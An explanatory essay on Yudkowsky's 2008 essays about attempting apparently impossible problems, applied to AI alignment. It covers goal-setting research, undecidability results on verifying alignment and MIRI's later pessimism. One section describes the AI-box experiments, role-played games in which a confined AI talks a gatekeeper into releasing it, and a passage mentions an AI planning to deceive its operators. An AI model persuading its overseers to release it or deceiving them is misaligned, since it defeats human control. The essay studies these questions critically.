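# Yudkowsky's "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!" and the Apparent Impossibility of AI Alignment

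## Why Yudkowsky says trying is not enough

*Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* is an essay about how to work on a problem that looks unsolvable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) and human reasoning, posted it on 8 October 2008 as the last of five short essays on the same theme. He most wanted people to take this approach to the safety of highly capable AI.

Yudkowsky was then 29 and had no university degree. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small Californian nonprofit he had co-founded in 2000, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wanted to build what he called Friendly AI, a highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people. Researchers now usually speak of alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Very few people worked on it in 2008. Yudkowsky found most of his readers through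 Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human thinking that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson and wrote for almost daily.

The series began on 1 October with *Trying to Try*. *Use the Try Harder, Luke* followed on 2 October, *On Doing the Impossible* on 6 October and *Make an Extraordinary Effort* on 7 October. Yudkowsky later collected the essays, with a closing piece called *Final Words*, under the title *Challenging the Difficult*. They also form Part Y of his ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

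### How trying becomes its own goal

Yudkowsky (2008) begins *Trying to Try* with Yoda's advice to his pupil in *Star Wars* that there is no try, only doing or not doing. For years Yudkowsky had thought this advice was stupid, because nobody can simply choose to succeed and no plan is certain to work.

He changed his mind through the philosophical distinction between a thing and its quotation. For example, snow is cold, while "snow" is a word with four letters. Facts and beliefs differ in a similar way. People normally talk about the world, and have to shift into a special mode to talk about their beliefs about it.

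In Yudkowsky's example, someone who says "I'm going to flip that switch" means that she will form a plan likely to end with a flipped switch, and then carry it out. Everybody knows the plan could fail, but her goal is a flipped switch, not a 97.2% chance of one.

If she says instead that she will *try* to flip it, she usually means the same thing with a warning that she might fail, and Yudkowsky does not object to the warning. He worries that the word can change her goal. Flipping the switch already involved trying, so if trying becomes her goal, she is trying to try. She can meet that goal by having a plan that might flip the switch, even if the switch never flips.

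The new goal, doing her best, is far easier to reach because she judges for herself whether she has reached it. Feeling that she has worked hard doesn't flip a switch, but it can convince her that she did her best, and Yudkowsky thinks almost any amount of work will be enough to do so.

His worked case is a man who wants to try to make a million dollars. The man has bought lunch, has one dollar left, and spends it on a lottery ticket. He has maximised his chance of reaching the goal with the resources available, which, as Yudkowsky remarks, sounds like a definition of intelligence. And within those limits he may be right. Suppose the ticket has one chance in ten million. Keeping the dollar has none, so the ticket is the better plan. The mistake came earlier, when he counted one dollar as everything he had. If he also counts his savings, ten years of work and the people he might persuade to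 invest, then a business with one chance in a thousand is ten thousand times better than the ticket. (Yudkowsky gives no odds. These only show how large the gap can be.)

Let *p(a)* be the chance that plan *a* works. Someone who wants the million looks for the available plan with the highest *p(a)*. Someone who wants to *have maximised p(a)* can do the same, but he can also narrow the comparison until the plan he already has ranks first. Yudkowsky says people do this by inventing a worse alternative, or by declaring that whatever they were willing to spend was all they had. His remedy is to ask what needs to be done instead of what one can do, even though the answer might be to spend three times one's life savings.

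Yudkowsky thinks an ideal planner would not have this problem. A self-modifying AI could plan how it plans. It would look for the way of planning that gives the best chance of a flipped switch, adopt it, look again and find nothing to change. He calls this state a reflective equilibrium. For such a machine the two goals lead to the same action, since it would check the claim "I have maximised *p(a)*" against the real *p(a)*, whereas people check it against a feeling of having done enough. This holds only for a planner that already wants the result and assesses itself accurately, so it guarantees nothing about any AI that somebody might actually build.

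The philosophers Holguín and Lederman (2023), in *Trying without fail*, argue that anyone who tries to try to do something thereby tries to do it, and that the two are the same act. They use "try" permissively, so that a person who bought plane tickets to Nepal can count as having tried to climb Everest. If they are right, Yudkowsky's argument has a problem as a thesis about the verb, because he has not found two different activities. But their conclusion also helps him. If trying to try cannot fail, a person who adopts trying as a target has chosen a target they cannot miss. A person who buys a lottery ticket and the founder of a business both try to get rich, but they would consider the job finished at different points. Holguín and Lederman also hold that a person can try without wanting to succeed, for instance by pushing a wall as hard as possible to prove that it will not fall over.

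In *There is no try*, Nate Soares, a later head of Yudkowsky's institute, turned the distinction into an exercise. He recommends avoiding the word "try" for a few weeks, so that people learn to notice when "trying" means concrete, fruitful action and when it means waiting until they can safely say they tried. He grants that the word is useful in a sentence like "I'm trying to prove this lemma; can you help?"

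### The five-minute rule

Yudkowsky's second post, *Use the Try Harder, Luke*, conveys a rule through a comic, invented argument on a film set between the director George Lucas and Mark Hamill, the actor who plays Yoda's pupil Luke. In the scene, Luke uses the Force to raise his sunken spaceship partly out of a swamp, loses his hold, declares the task impossible and walks away. The fictional Hamill is appalled. He objects that the ship had begun to rise, which shows that the task is feasible, that a teacher with eight hundred years of experience has just told Luke he can do it, and that without the ship Luke will spend the rest of his life in a swamp. Hamill begs Lucas to have Luke try for five minutes before giving up. Lucas refuses, and says that the audience won't notice anything odd, because real people wouldn't try for five minutes either, even if the fate of humanity were at stake.

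The rule is to try for at least five minutes before giving up. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* Yudkowsky calls this a technique but says it would not be enough for Friendly AI, because a person can sit through five minutes by the clock just to have a defence afterwards. Any other instruction to try can be abused in the same way.

One reader replied that the joke works only if Luke believes his teacher. If Luke had tried to lift the ship with his arms, he might have shifted one end a little and then sensibly stopped, even if the galaxy's best weightlifting coach had told him to continue. Another reader wrote a parable about an alien who plans to reach the stars in a machine that gains ten per cent in speed every second. He refuses to study energy and motion first, because that would mean admitting he might fail. The parable seems to mock Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI could improve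 itself at a compounding rate. Neither reply weakens the five-minute rule much, because five minutes is so little time to lose. Both are stronger objections to spending a career on a problem without first asking whether a solution is possible.

### Three levels of effort

Yudkowsky ranks the levels of effort open to someone who does want the result, and he takes the names of the lower two from Japanese.

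The lowest level is *tsuyoku naritai*, "I want to become stronger". A person at this level keeps improving on past failures instead of humbly confessing them. The next level is *isshokenmei*, a desperate effort, as if one's life were at stake. In *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, Yudkowsky traces the word to the loyalty that a samurai owed in return for his position; its characters include those for "life" and "land". This level adds intensity to steady improvement, but no new direction. He observes that anyone can summon the willpower for thirty seconds to lift more than usual, but that doesn't help if they need to lift a truck.

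For the truck he proposes a third level, the extraordinary effort. It means acting in ways that school did not teach, that other people do not expect and may not understand, and if necessary going around the usual institutions. (A fourth level, the demand to do the impossible, comes a day later.)

Yudkowsky places the extraordinary effort above the desperate one partly by comparing two countries. Japan has an everyday word for desperate effort, *isshokenmei*, and more studious students, yet it did not lead the United States in science, so he concludes that taking risks and breaking from the crowd must matter at least as much. This is weak evidence, since the two countries differ in many other ways. One reader answered that Japan was ahead on patents per person, and others replied that patents are a poor measure of innovation. A stronger objection came from a commenter who said that Japanese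 children hear *isshokenmei* constantly from nursery school on, and that a parent who says it before an exam means little more than "try your best". If so, the word Yudkowsky used for desperate effort had already come to mean the kind of trying he warned against.

Yudkowsky considers the third level both higher and more dangerous. Someone who strains too hard at a weight may tear a muscle, perhaps permanently, while someone who tries a clever new way to move the truck may blow it up, along with any number of bystanders. He also compares a businessman who works desperately to avoid bankruptcy with one who goes to extraordinary lengths to make a profit because he has an embezzlement to hide. Mistakes made with unusual methods can harm other people, a point that later critics of heroic effort took up. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky offers the advice he once gave a boy who wanted to change the rules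 of a game because he was bored. He told the boy to break rules only for an overwhelmingly good reason, and said that even this would bring enough trouble for a lifetime.

He then turns to people who had told him that work on Friendly AI was futile. Some said that powerful corporations would build the first AIs and care only about profit. Others said that the military would build them as weapons. Yudkowsky disagreed about how AI would arrive, but he says that even if he believed what they believed, he would not shrug and go on his way. He would take the forecast as a reason to aim for something other than the default outcome.

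Large companies did go on to build the leading AI systems, as forecast, but the reply still holds because this alone did not show that nobody could influence how they did it. The reply leaves open whether any unusual course of action available to Yudkowsky would have worked. His own plan was a "brain in a box in a basement", a small, privately funded project that would not need most people, or even ten per cent of them, to act outside their comfort zone. For the same reason, he rejected the advice to earn a doctorate and publish on ordinary topics first, a detour he estimated at ten years or more. People already disputed whether a small group could pull so far ahead of everyone else, and Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it at length on Overcoming Bias later that year.

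### When half-hearted trying is right

Several readers thought Yudkowsky's criticism of trying was unfair. In a comment on *Trying to Try*, Stuart Armstrong recalled that he had tried to be a historian and failed, and had tried to be a mathematician and succeeded. He wrote that giving up sleep and everything else for history would have been dumb, because a hard goal that is not that important deserves only superficial trying.

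Yudkowsky can grant this. He objects to people who tell themselves that they are doing their utmost, and Armstrong did not think he was. Another commenter, DanielLC, aptly described making a limited effort and admitting it as trying "the optimal amount". Still, Armstrong's case shows that the essay needs a rule for deciding which goals merit more than that, because it makes little sense to ask "What needs to be done?" about every goal. An anonymous reader added that someone who asks only that question, and never what he is able to do, will end up gambling, a problem for an essay that uses a lottery ticket as its example of bad reasoning.

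Alan Crowe objected that, as an engineer, he tries things to find out what goes wrong. The second rocket may explode like the first, but this time he will be recording the telemetry. Crowe said "try" can mean running an experiment to get information, or it can mean the faint-heartedness Yudkowsky describes. He feared that the second meaning was keeping Yudkowsky from seeing the first. Yudkowsky had said that he was not ready to write code for a general AI. Crowe pointed out that he therefore could not fail early either, and would never discover that the goal was further off than he supposed.

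Richard Hollerith called this highly irresponsible, because he regarded tinkering with designs for general AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. In a similar exchange under *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, one reader asked whether anybody could master the blade without beginning to cut. Another answered that if a single slip would almost certainly take your leg off, you should practise with a foam sword until you are a master. The main question is whether the trial can be made survivable. Crowe's rocket was presumably unmanned. His advice seems clearly better than waiting when a failed test costs only money, but the decision is harder when nobody can say beforehand how much harm a failure will do.

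Nick Tarleton also raised a complaint about honesty. He wrote that "I will do X" feels like overconfidence when he doesn't think success probable, and like an outright lie if he then fails. A commenter called Dagon traced the problem to "going to", which can state an intention or make a prediction. This seems right, and it is compatible with Yudkowsky's point, because a person can intend a result without predicting it. Katja Grace suggested that people say "try" out of modesty, since announcing that they will achieve something worthwhile implies that they are better than those around them. The danger, in her view, is that they then forget to do more than try.

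### What research on goal-setting adds

Yudkowsky cites no experiments for his claim about human nature. The nearest body of research comes from the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who spent decades comparing people told to "do your best" with people given a specific, difficult target. In the meta-analyses they reviewed in 1990, people with specific, difficult targets performed better by between 0.42 and 0.80 standard deviations, which means the average person with such a target outperformed roughly 66 to 79 per cent of those told to do their best. Locke and Latham's explanation, which is close to Yudkowsky's, is that "do your best" contains no outside standard, so people set their own and accept a wide range of performance.

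The advantage shrinks as tasks get more complex. In 1987, Robert Wood, Anthony Mento and Locke examined 125 studies and found an effect of 0.76 on simple tasks such as reacting quickly, against 0.42 on complex ones such as business simulations and scientific work. Locke and Latham's theory changed accordingly. Swann, Buchan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity* that it now also recommends learning goals for people new to a complex task, which are goals to work out how to do the task rather than to reach a score. They also report that setting goals raises physical activity by about 0.55 standard deviations, and that the goals don't have to be specific to have an effect.

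Research on sport gives less support to the slogan that ends Yudkowsky's first essay, that one should win or fail. A meta-analysis by Williamson and colleagues, listed in *Mapping 50 Years of Sport Psychology–Performance Meta-Analyses*, found that goal-setting had an average effect of 0.47 on performance. The effect was 1.36 for goals about process, such as keeping to a technique, 0.44 for goals about one's own standard of performance, and 0.09 for goals about the outcome, such as winning. The figure for process goals is so large that it calls for caution. Even so, athletes seem to gain very little from being told to aim to win, perhaps because most of them already want to and need to know what to do next.

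There is also nothing wrong with having a plan, as long as the plan does not become the goal. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) pooled 21 studies of a method in which people picture the result they want, then the obstacle in their way, and then decide what they will do if they meet it. The method improved their success by 0.34 standard deviations, though the true figure may be lower because the published studies showed some bias towards positive results.

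Hard targets also have side effects. In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Lisa Ordóñez and three colleagues argued that such targets narrow attention, encourage excessive risk and cheating, and hinder learning. In one of their examples, the American retailer Sears set its car-repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour, and the staff responded by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs. Locke and Latham replied that the critics relied too heavily on anecdotes. Swann and colleagues nonetheless warn that hard targets can cause exercisers stress, inhibit their learning and lead to unethical behaviour, such as exaggerating how much they have done. For some clients they suggest open goals, which cannot be failed, though Yudkowsky would presumably regard such goals as the very problem he warns about.

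None of these studies tested his advice, because they did not compare people who resolved to succeed with people who resolved to try, and the participants worked on tasks that somebody already knew how to do. Swann and colleagues tell practitioners to check that a client has the knowledge and skill for a task before setting a specific performance target. By Yudkowsky's account, nobody in 2008 had the knowledge to build a Friendly AI.

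## The demand to do the impossible and the AI-box experiments

People often call a problem impossible when nobody knows how to solve it. In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky distinguishes between having a mathematical proof that no solution exists, given certain axioms, and meaning "I can't see any way to do that." He realised that he had always meant the second when he used the word himself.

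Yudkowsky blames confusion for the apparent impossibility. Physicists know roughly how a star burns, so they know how hard it would be to build one, and engineers understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them will turn forever. But people who don't understand a field search their minds for a route to the solution, find none and conclude that none exists, although they have only learned something about their own knowledge. They can't tell how much work will remain once the confusion clears, and they never find out if they give up.

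Yudkowsky's evidence comes from his own career, in which each problem came to look easier while the total amount of work grew. In 1998 he wrote a long proposal for an AI that would improve itself. Brian Atkins, an entrepreneur who later became his institute's first funder, asked whether a team of reasonable size could build it. Yudkowsky told him it would take thirty years and a Manhattan Project. A year or two later he thought that a small organisation could at least start on the programming tools, and he founded the institute on that plan. He had also dismissed Friendly AI at first, because he thought it required deceiving a superintelligence about the right course of action. He later came to see it as extremely difficult rather than impossible, which, he notes, increased his workload.

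This is thin evidence, because it mostly concerns how hard the problems felt, and a problem can become less frightening without coming any closer to a solution. Yudkowsky's early plan for the institute had also made the problem look smaller, yet by 2008 he considered that plan entirely wrong.

Yudkowsky came away from these years with a new understanding of perseverance. He had thought it meant working fourteen hours a day, which he could not do, but he came to think that it works on several timescales. Over seconds, it means not running away at the first sign of difficulty. Over hours, it means working, which he still found a constant struggle. Over years, it means staying with a problem when other work would pay better, which came naturally to him. He thought most researchers on general AI lacked the long-term kind. In his view, they worked on it because they believed they had found a way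 to solve it in five years, and would not have committed to forty years on a nearly impossible problem.

Yudkowsky writes that most people should stick to possible problems, and that even the exceptions should do so most of the time. In his poker metaphor, exceptional talent only earns a seat at the table, and the chips are the years of one's life. He calls knowing when to lose hope an important skill but gives no rule for it. One reader on Overcoming Bias asked for a way to rank impossible problems, so that people could tell which to take on.

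### Intending to win

In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky adds a fourth level of effort to the three he had already described. He illustrates it with the AI-box experiment, a text conversation in which one person plays a confined AI and asks another, the gatekeeper, to release it. The lower levels offer little to a player who sees no way to win. Even an extraordinary effort may produce only five minutes of odd ideas, none of them good enough, and the player can then say they made an extraordinary effort.

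Yudkowsky replaces the goal of making an effort, of any kind, with the goal of getting out of the box. He anticipates the obvious objection that a person can't simply choose to succeed, and answers, "True. Now shut up and do the impossible."

The demand works as a rule about when to stop rather than a method for succeeding, since he concedes the point. A player whose ideas have all failed has learned only that those ideas don't work, and the problem is still unsolved.

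Yudkowsky describes the resulting state as an awful tension and warns the player against escaping it by seizing on a bad solution or persuading himself that he will win. He thinks such faith makes people careless, because they trust the universe to be fair and may then make only a middling effort. To avoid false solutions, he recommends keeping in mind every reason for failure, such as the fact that the gatekeeper can always answer "No". He adds that someone who can say exactly why something is impossible is often close to a solution.

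All this requires a person to intend something without expecting it. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes sense. Paul Grice argued in 1971 that intending to do something requires believing that you will do it. Donald Davidson replied with the example of a man who presses hard on his pen, intending to make ten legible carbon copies, with no confidence that the tenth will be readable. Michael Bratman later held that it is irrational to intend to do something you believe you won't do, but not something you are unsure you will do.

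Yudkowsky's advice fits Bratman's position quite well. He tells his reader not to believe in success, but he also says that anyone who believes at heart that they will fail won't hold themselves to a high enough standard. He expects every technique he already knows to fail, but he might find another, so he can coherently intend to win.

Yudkowsky's psychological claim, that people who think success is unlikely tend to just go through the motions, is more doubtful. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market, and the chemists who design them know this, yet they don't seem to work carelessly. Low odds may tempt people to put in less effort, but he gives no evidence that they usually do.

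### Why he gave no odds

People often asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that he or anyone else would build a Friendly AI. In 2008 he declined to give a probability. He thought the chance was not zero, because the problem was not truly impossible, but he could not tell whether it was beyond human ability or his own. He had solved some problems that he once thought looked impossible, but this one was harder and he planned to work on it longer. Any number he gave would have been very unstable, because it would have depended heavily on his own later choices and on things he did not yet know.

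A commenter on Overcoming Bias replied that people who know this little about the details should take the "outside view" and estimate from how similar cases turned out. That is good advice when somebody can say which cases are similar. Heavier-than-air flight once looked impossible but was eventually achieved, while many inventors thought perpetual motion, which is impossible, was merely difficult.

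Still, declining to give odds is a problem, because Yudkowsky wanted people to reserve this kind of effort for very special occasions. Nobody can judge whether an occasion qualifies without at least a rough idea of the chance of success. An enormous benefit could justify the work at low odds, but a person choosing between two such problems would need to compare their odds.

Yudkowsky was much more definite about proposals that needed only ordinary effort. People brought him plans to keep an AI in a box, to build communities of AIs that would be safe together even though no single member was trustworthy, or to "just make an AI that does X". He said each plan's flaws would take a long time to explain, so he offered a general rule instead. Friendly AI is impossible in the sense that nobody can see how to do it, so anyone whose solution involves nothing that looks impossible has probably misunderstood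 the problem.

The rule is a reasonable way to decide which proposals to read first, but it cannot refute any of them, because it assumes the difficulty that a good proposal would remove. One reader pointed out that the Wright brothers had found a clever shortcut. Similarly, it seemed obvious for centuries that two people needed to share a secret before they could exchange coded messages, until Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way around this in 1976. Their method fits on a page, though finding it took more than an ordinary effort. Yudkowsky writes that he supposes one could take such a shortcut if there really were one, but he had yet to find any.

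### Is alignment impossible in the strict sense?

Yudkowsky's argument depends on Friendly AI being impossible only in the sense that nobody can see a way to do it. Remmelt Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, questions this. Ellen quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a problem may seem less impossible after a year or five of study, and replies that study sometimes ends in a proof that no solution exists. The mathematician David Hilbert spent decades trying to put mathematics on secure foundations, and was still declaring "We will know!" after Kurt Gödel had obtained his first incompleteness theorem. Ellen grants that safe AI might instead prove possible, as flight did, but objects that Yudkowsky asserted this without proof. Funders had spent tens of millions of dollars assuming that a solution exists, and Ellen suggested spending a few million to investigate whether one does.

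This is a fair criticism, and the suggestion seems sensible. Ellen's own case for impossibility is weaker. Ellen describes control as a loop in which a system detects and models what is happening, simulates the effects of acting, compares them with its goals and corrects them. An AI that maintained and reproduced its own hardware would have countless side effects, and its control loop could track only a few of them. Over time, components whose side effects helped them persist and multiply would become more common. Machines and people also need different conditions, such as temperature. Silicon melts only above 1,400 °C, while human bodies need roughly room temperature. Ellen concludes that the machines would eventually make the Earth unfit for people.

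One reader of *The Control Problem* asked where the promised logical necessity was, since the machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen includes no formal reasoning, which the argument needs to show that keeping people alive takes more control than is possible. Control is never complete, as Ellen says, but incomplete control can be enough for some purposes. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room at 20 °C without tracking a single air molecule. Ellen doesn't measure how much control is needed to keep people alive or how much is possible.

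Computer science offers a more exact kind of impossibility. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025, *Scientific Reports*) starts from a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

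*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), a preprint, sketches a proof that no program can correctly decide for every AI whether it is aligned. Suppose that a judge function can mark any output as acceptable or not, given the input, and call an AI aligned if all its outputs are acceptable. Suppose also that a verifier *V* can read the code of any AI and always correctly determine whether it is aligned. An opponent can then write an AI, *M*, that contains a copy of *V* and runs it on *M*'s own code. If *V* returns "aligned", *M* produces an unacceptable output. If *V* returns "misaligned", *M* produces only acceptable ones. Either way *V* is wrong about *M*, which contradicts the assumption that *V* is always correct.

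This shows that no *V* gives the right answer for every *M*, but some programs are still easy to check, such as one that ignores its input and always prints "0". Engineers who want a safe AI do not have to build the program that contradicts *V*. They need only one program they can verify, and they can design it with verification in mind. Melo and colleagues therefore propose starting from components already proved to be aligned and combining them only by operations that preserve alignment. Designers could construct infinitely many aligned programs this way, even though no procedure could sort all programs into aligned and misaligned.

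They also give a case that is decidable without such a construction. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input. If its inputs are *L* bits long, a tester could in principle run all 2<sup>*L*</sup> of them and check each output. This is impractical, since even a 300-bit input has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. A design that needs less computation runs the judge on each output as it appears and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This works only if the network is certain to finish, and an agent that calls a network in a loop may never finish. They therefore propose forcing the whole system to stop after a limited number of steps.

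The design shows that provable alignment is possible relative to a judge function. But the judge would have to be a program that recognises whether an output accords with human values, and nobody knows how to write one. Writing it would involve most of the difficulty of Friendly AI. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge would be the main practical obstacle, and that being able to decide whether a system is aligned does not make it aligned.

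Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a certificate for one fixed machine is not enough, because a general AI could rewrite itself. He applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe through the next rewrite, and shows that no algorithm can decide this for every system. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. That seems to go too far. A program that switches for ever between two harmless behaviours keeps changing, and anyone who reads its code can see that it will stay harmless. As before, the theorem applies only to a procedure that must handle every case. Designers could restrict an AI to changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita thinks restrictions like this sacrifice generality, speed or the exactness of the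 guarantee. He may be right that the sacrifice would be large, but that does not show that alignment is impossible.

Other writers dispute how far these theorems reach. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in ways nobody can predict. Unpredictable behaviour can still have limits. Few people can predict a strong chess program's next move, but its programmers can ensure it is legal. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether a procedure could recognise traits such as being contained or moral. Proving these traits of an arbitrary machine is therefore not necessarily impossible.

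None of these arguments proves that alignment is impossible, and nobody has proved that a highly capable AI can be aligned with realistic human values.

### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky's example of doing the impossible began as an argument about containment. People kept asking him why researchers could not just keep a dangerous AI isolated in a computer. He answered that it would persuade someone to release it. They replied that they could not imagine anything it could say to make them release it, so he offered to test this by playing the AI himself.

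Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Each game took place in a private text chat. The players agreed beforehand on only two rules, that the conversation would last at least two hours and that both would keep its content secret. If the gatekeeper did not release the AI, Yudkowsky would pay him $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers released the AI.

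After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules for anyone who wanted to repeat the test. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper money or anything else outside the game. A release counts only if it is voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing certain words does not count as a win. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the minimum time is up, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. The gatekeeper decides alone, without consulting friends or a committee.

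Later, people who had heard of these results offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars, one of them $5,000, if he could persuade them. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped. He wrote that he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose. In a follow-up post, *Bah, everyone wants to be the gatekeeper. What we NEED are AIs*, he asked others to play the AI, because plenty of people had volunteered to be the gatekeeper and hardly any to be the AI.

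Yudkowsky never released the transcripts. In a July 2002 message headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, he explained that people would read them and say they would not have been convinced. As long as people did not know what had happened, he wrote, they would find it harder to argue that it could not happen to them.

Ron Garret, a commenter on the 2008 essay, called secret data "anathema to science". He argued that readers had only the players' word for what happened and could not rule out collusion. Garret later played the AI himself and lost. Another reader objected that if the games had exposed a real human weakness, people needed to know about it to guard against it. Yudkowsky's reason for secrecy does not address either complaint. Hal Finney, a reader of the original rules, had suggested letting outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game. This partial remedy would have documented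 how firmly the gatekeeper was committed without revealing anything about the game.

The best outside testimony comes from Russell Wallace, a gatekeeper who did not release the AI. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that he and Yudkowsky had followed both the letter and the spirit of the rules. He said he took the question of release seriously and was too absorbed to think about the money, but was never close to letting the AI out. Wallace is a fairly credible witness, since someone helping to stage a hoax about Yudkowsky's powers would be unlikely to report that they had not worked on him. But he can vouch only for his own game, which was one of those Yudkowsky lost.

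Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. He won three of five games, which would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent even if he had chosen the players at random. But according to LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, the players had approached him. Justin Corwin, who played the AI in 26 games and won many of them, approached his gatekeepers himself. Yudkowsky did worse once thousands of dollars were at stake, but three such games are too few to show that the money was the reason.

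The games do bear on the narrow claim that someone who can't imagine being persuaded can't be persuaded. The first two gatekeepers had said something close to this about themselves, and both then released the AI. If their reports are honest, the inference is unsafe, since even one counterexample would show that. The three later games add little here, because Yudkowsky thought those players were mostly curious and not sincerely convinced that they could hold out against a superintelligent AI.

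The games do not show how often people would release a real AI, which might face a committee, have months to talk, or escape without anyone's permission.

The AI-box experiments are also a poor model for alignment. Yudkowsky admits that the game never seemed impossible to him, only to other people. His wins therefore suggest that onlookers can be wrong about what is possible, but he needed the stronger claim that someone can solve a problem even when he sees no way to do it himself. An AI-box player also learns within hours whether he has won, while the builders of a Friendly AI might not discover a mistake until it was too late to correct it. Yudkowsky also lost some of the games despite making, by his own account, a desperate effort.

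## How Yudkowsky's view of alignment changed from 2008 to 2026

In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted a small, privately funded team to build a Friendly AI before anyone else built any highly capable AI. By 2024 he thought people should not attempt alignment until they had found a way to make themselves smarter. He never called the problem strictly impossible, but he lost nearly all hope that anyone would solve it in time.

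### The plan to build it themselves

About a week before he posted *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky explained in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) why he was not yet writing any code. In late 2002 he had realised that the AI he proposed in 1997 would have been lethal, to the extent that the proposal made sense at all. He decided that he had to say "I'm not ready" and wait until he knew it was safe to proceed. He thought being more careful than his rivals would not be enough, because the danger did not depend on how he compared with them. In the comments he said he wanted a precise definition of friendliness, a mathematical proof that the AI would have this property when it started, and a theory of what would happen when it modified itself.

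Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, replied that Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to build powerful AI first, because it was one small group among many and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Legg thought it made more sense to try to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it. Yudkowsky answered that doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI", and that nobody could see what the problem demanded while thinking about rivals and time pressure. Legg was right about the race, since large companies, including DeepMind, went on to build the leading systems, but nobody yet knows whether his alternative will work.

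Yudkowsky's plan had changed little by 2013, when he and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, met three critics of MIRI's strategy. They were Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. In the transcript (MIRI, 2014), Yudkowsky says that civilisation is not handling the problem, so MIRI's mission is to "just go do it". He no longer insisted that the work happen in MIRI's basement. But he had never had much hope of approaching a careless project that was about to destroy the world and making its AI safe by giving it some results.

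Yudkowsky thought engineers had to design for safety from the beginning. A safe design would leave some parts unconstrained. For example, it would not matter how a program searched for a mathematical proof, because another program could check the result. But he knew of no way to add safety afterwards to a powerful system made of arbitrary parts. He did not think testing would solve this either. A system that behaves well in 10,000 simulations will probably behave well in the next one, but the real world differs from the simulations, and superintelligence would change conditions that no test had varied. Steinhardt saw more of a sliding scale, where the more safety research engineers had to draw on, the later they could add safety.

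This disagreement helps explain Yudkowsky's later pessimism. Muehlhauser said at the meeting that the quickest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning", and the industry took roughly that route. If Yudkowsky was right about design, each success of large neural networks made alignment less likely.

### MIRI's research push fails

From 2013 MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions and reason about itself. In 2017 it turned to a new programme that involved more engineering. Nate Soares, by then MIRI's head, wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the work to keep focusing mainly on it. MIRI (2024) quoted this statement in an account of its strategy changes, along with Yudkowsky's remark from late 2021 that he saw no way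 out "through hard work alone".

The failure might mean that alignment is extremely hard, or only that MIRI had chosen the wrong approach. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, leaned towards the second explanation. She thought MIRI had favoured logic and mostly ignored learning theory, which studies how systems learn from data. She also pointed to game theory, information theory and the theory of computation as fields where people had turned vague ideas into exact mathematics with little data.

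Yudkowsky disputed her account of the history, saying MIRI had deliberately picked areas with sharp formal criteria so that inexperienced researchers could learn to recognise a wrong answer. If much of that early work was practice, its lack of results is weak evidence about alignment.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Overcoming Bias. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He gave no chance to the schemes of Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. He expected Chris Olah's research on the inner workings of neural networks to produce, at best, a speculative warning that an AI might be planning to deceive its operators. He predicted that managers would ask what to do, learn that nobody knew, and carry on because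 their rivals were close behind. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he thought Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

Yudkowsky put the chance of survival at 0 per cent. He evidently meant a small number that rounds to zero, because he wrote of doubling it "from 0% to 0%". People find it hard to keep working for gains they can't see, so he suggested that they aim to help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured in log odds of survival.

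If *p* is the chance of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. In base 2, every doubling of the odds adds one bit.

| Odds of survival | Log odds (bits) | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1024 | −10 | 0.10% |
| 1:512 | −9 | 0.19% |
| 1:32 | −5 | 3.0% |
| 1:1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2:1 | 1 | 67% |

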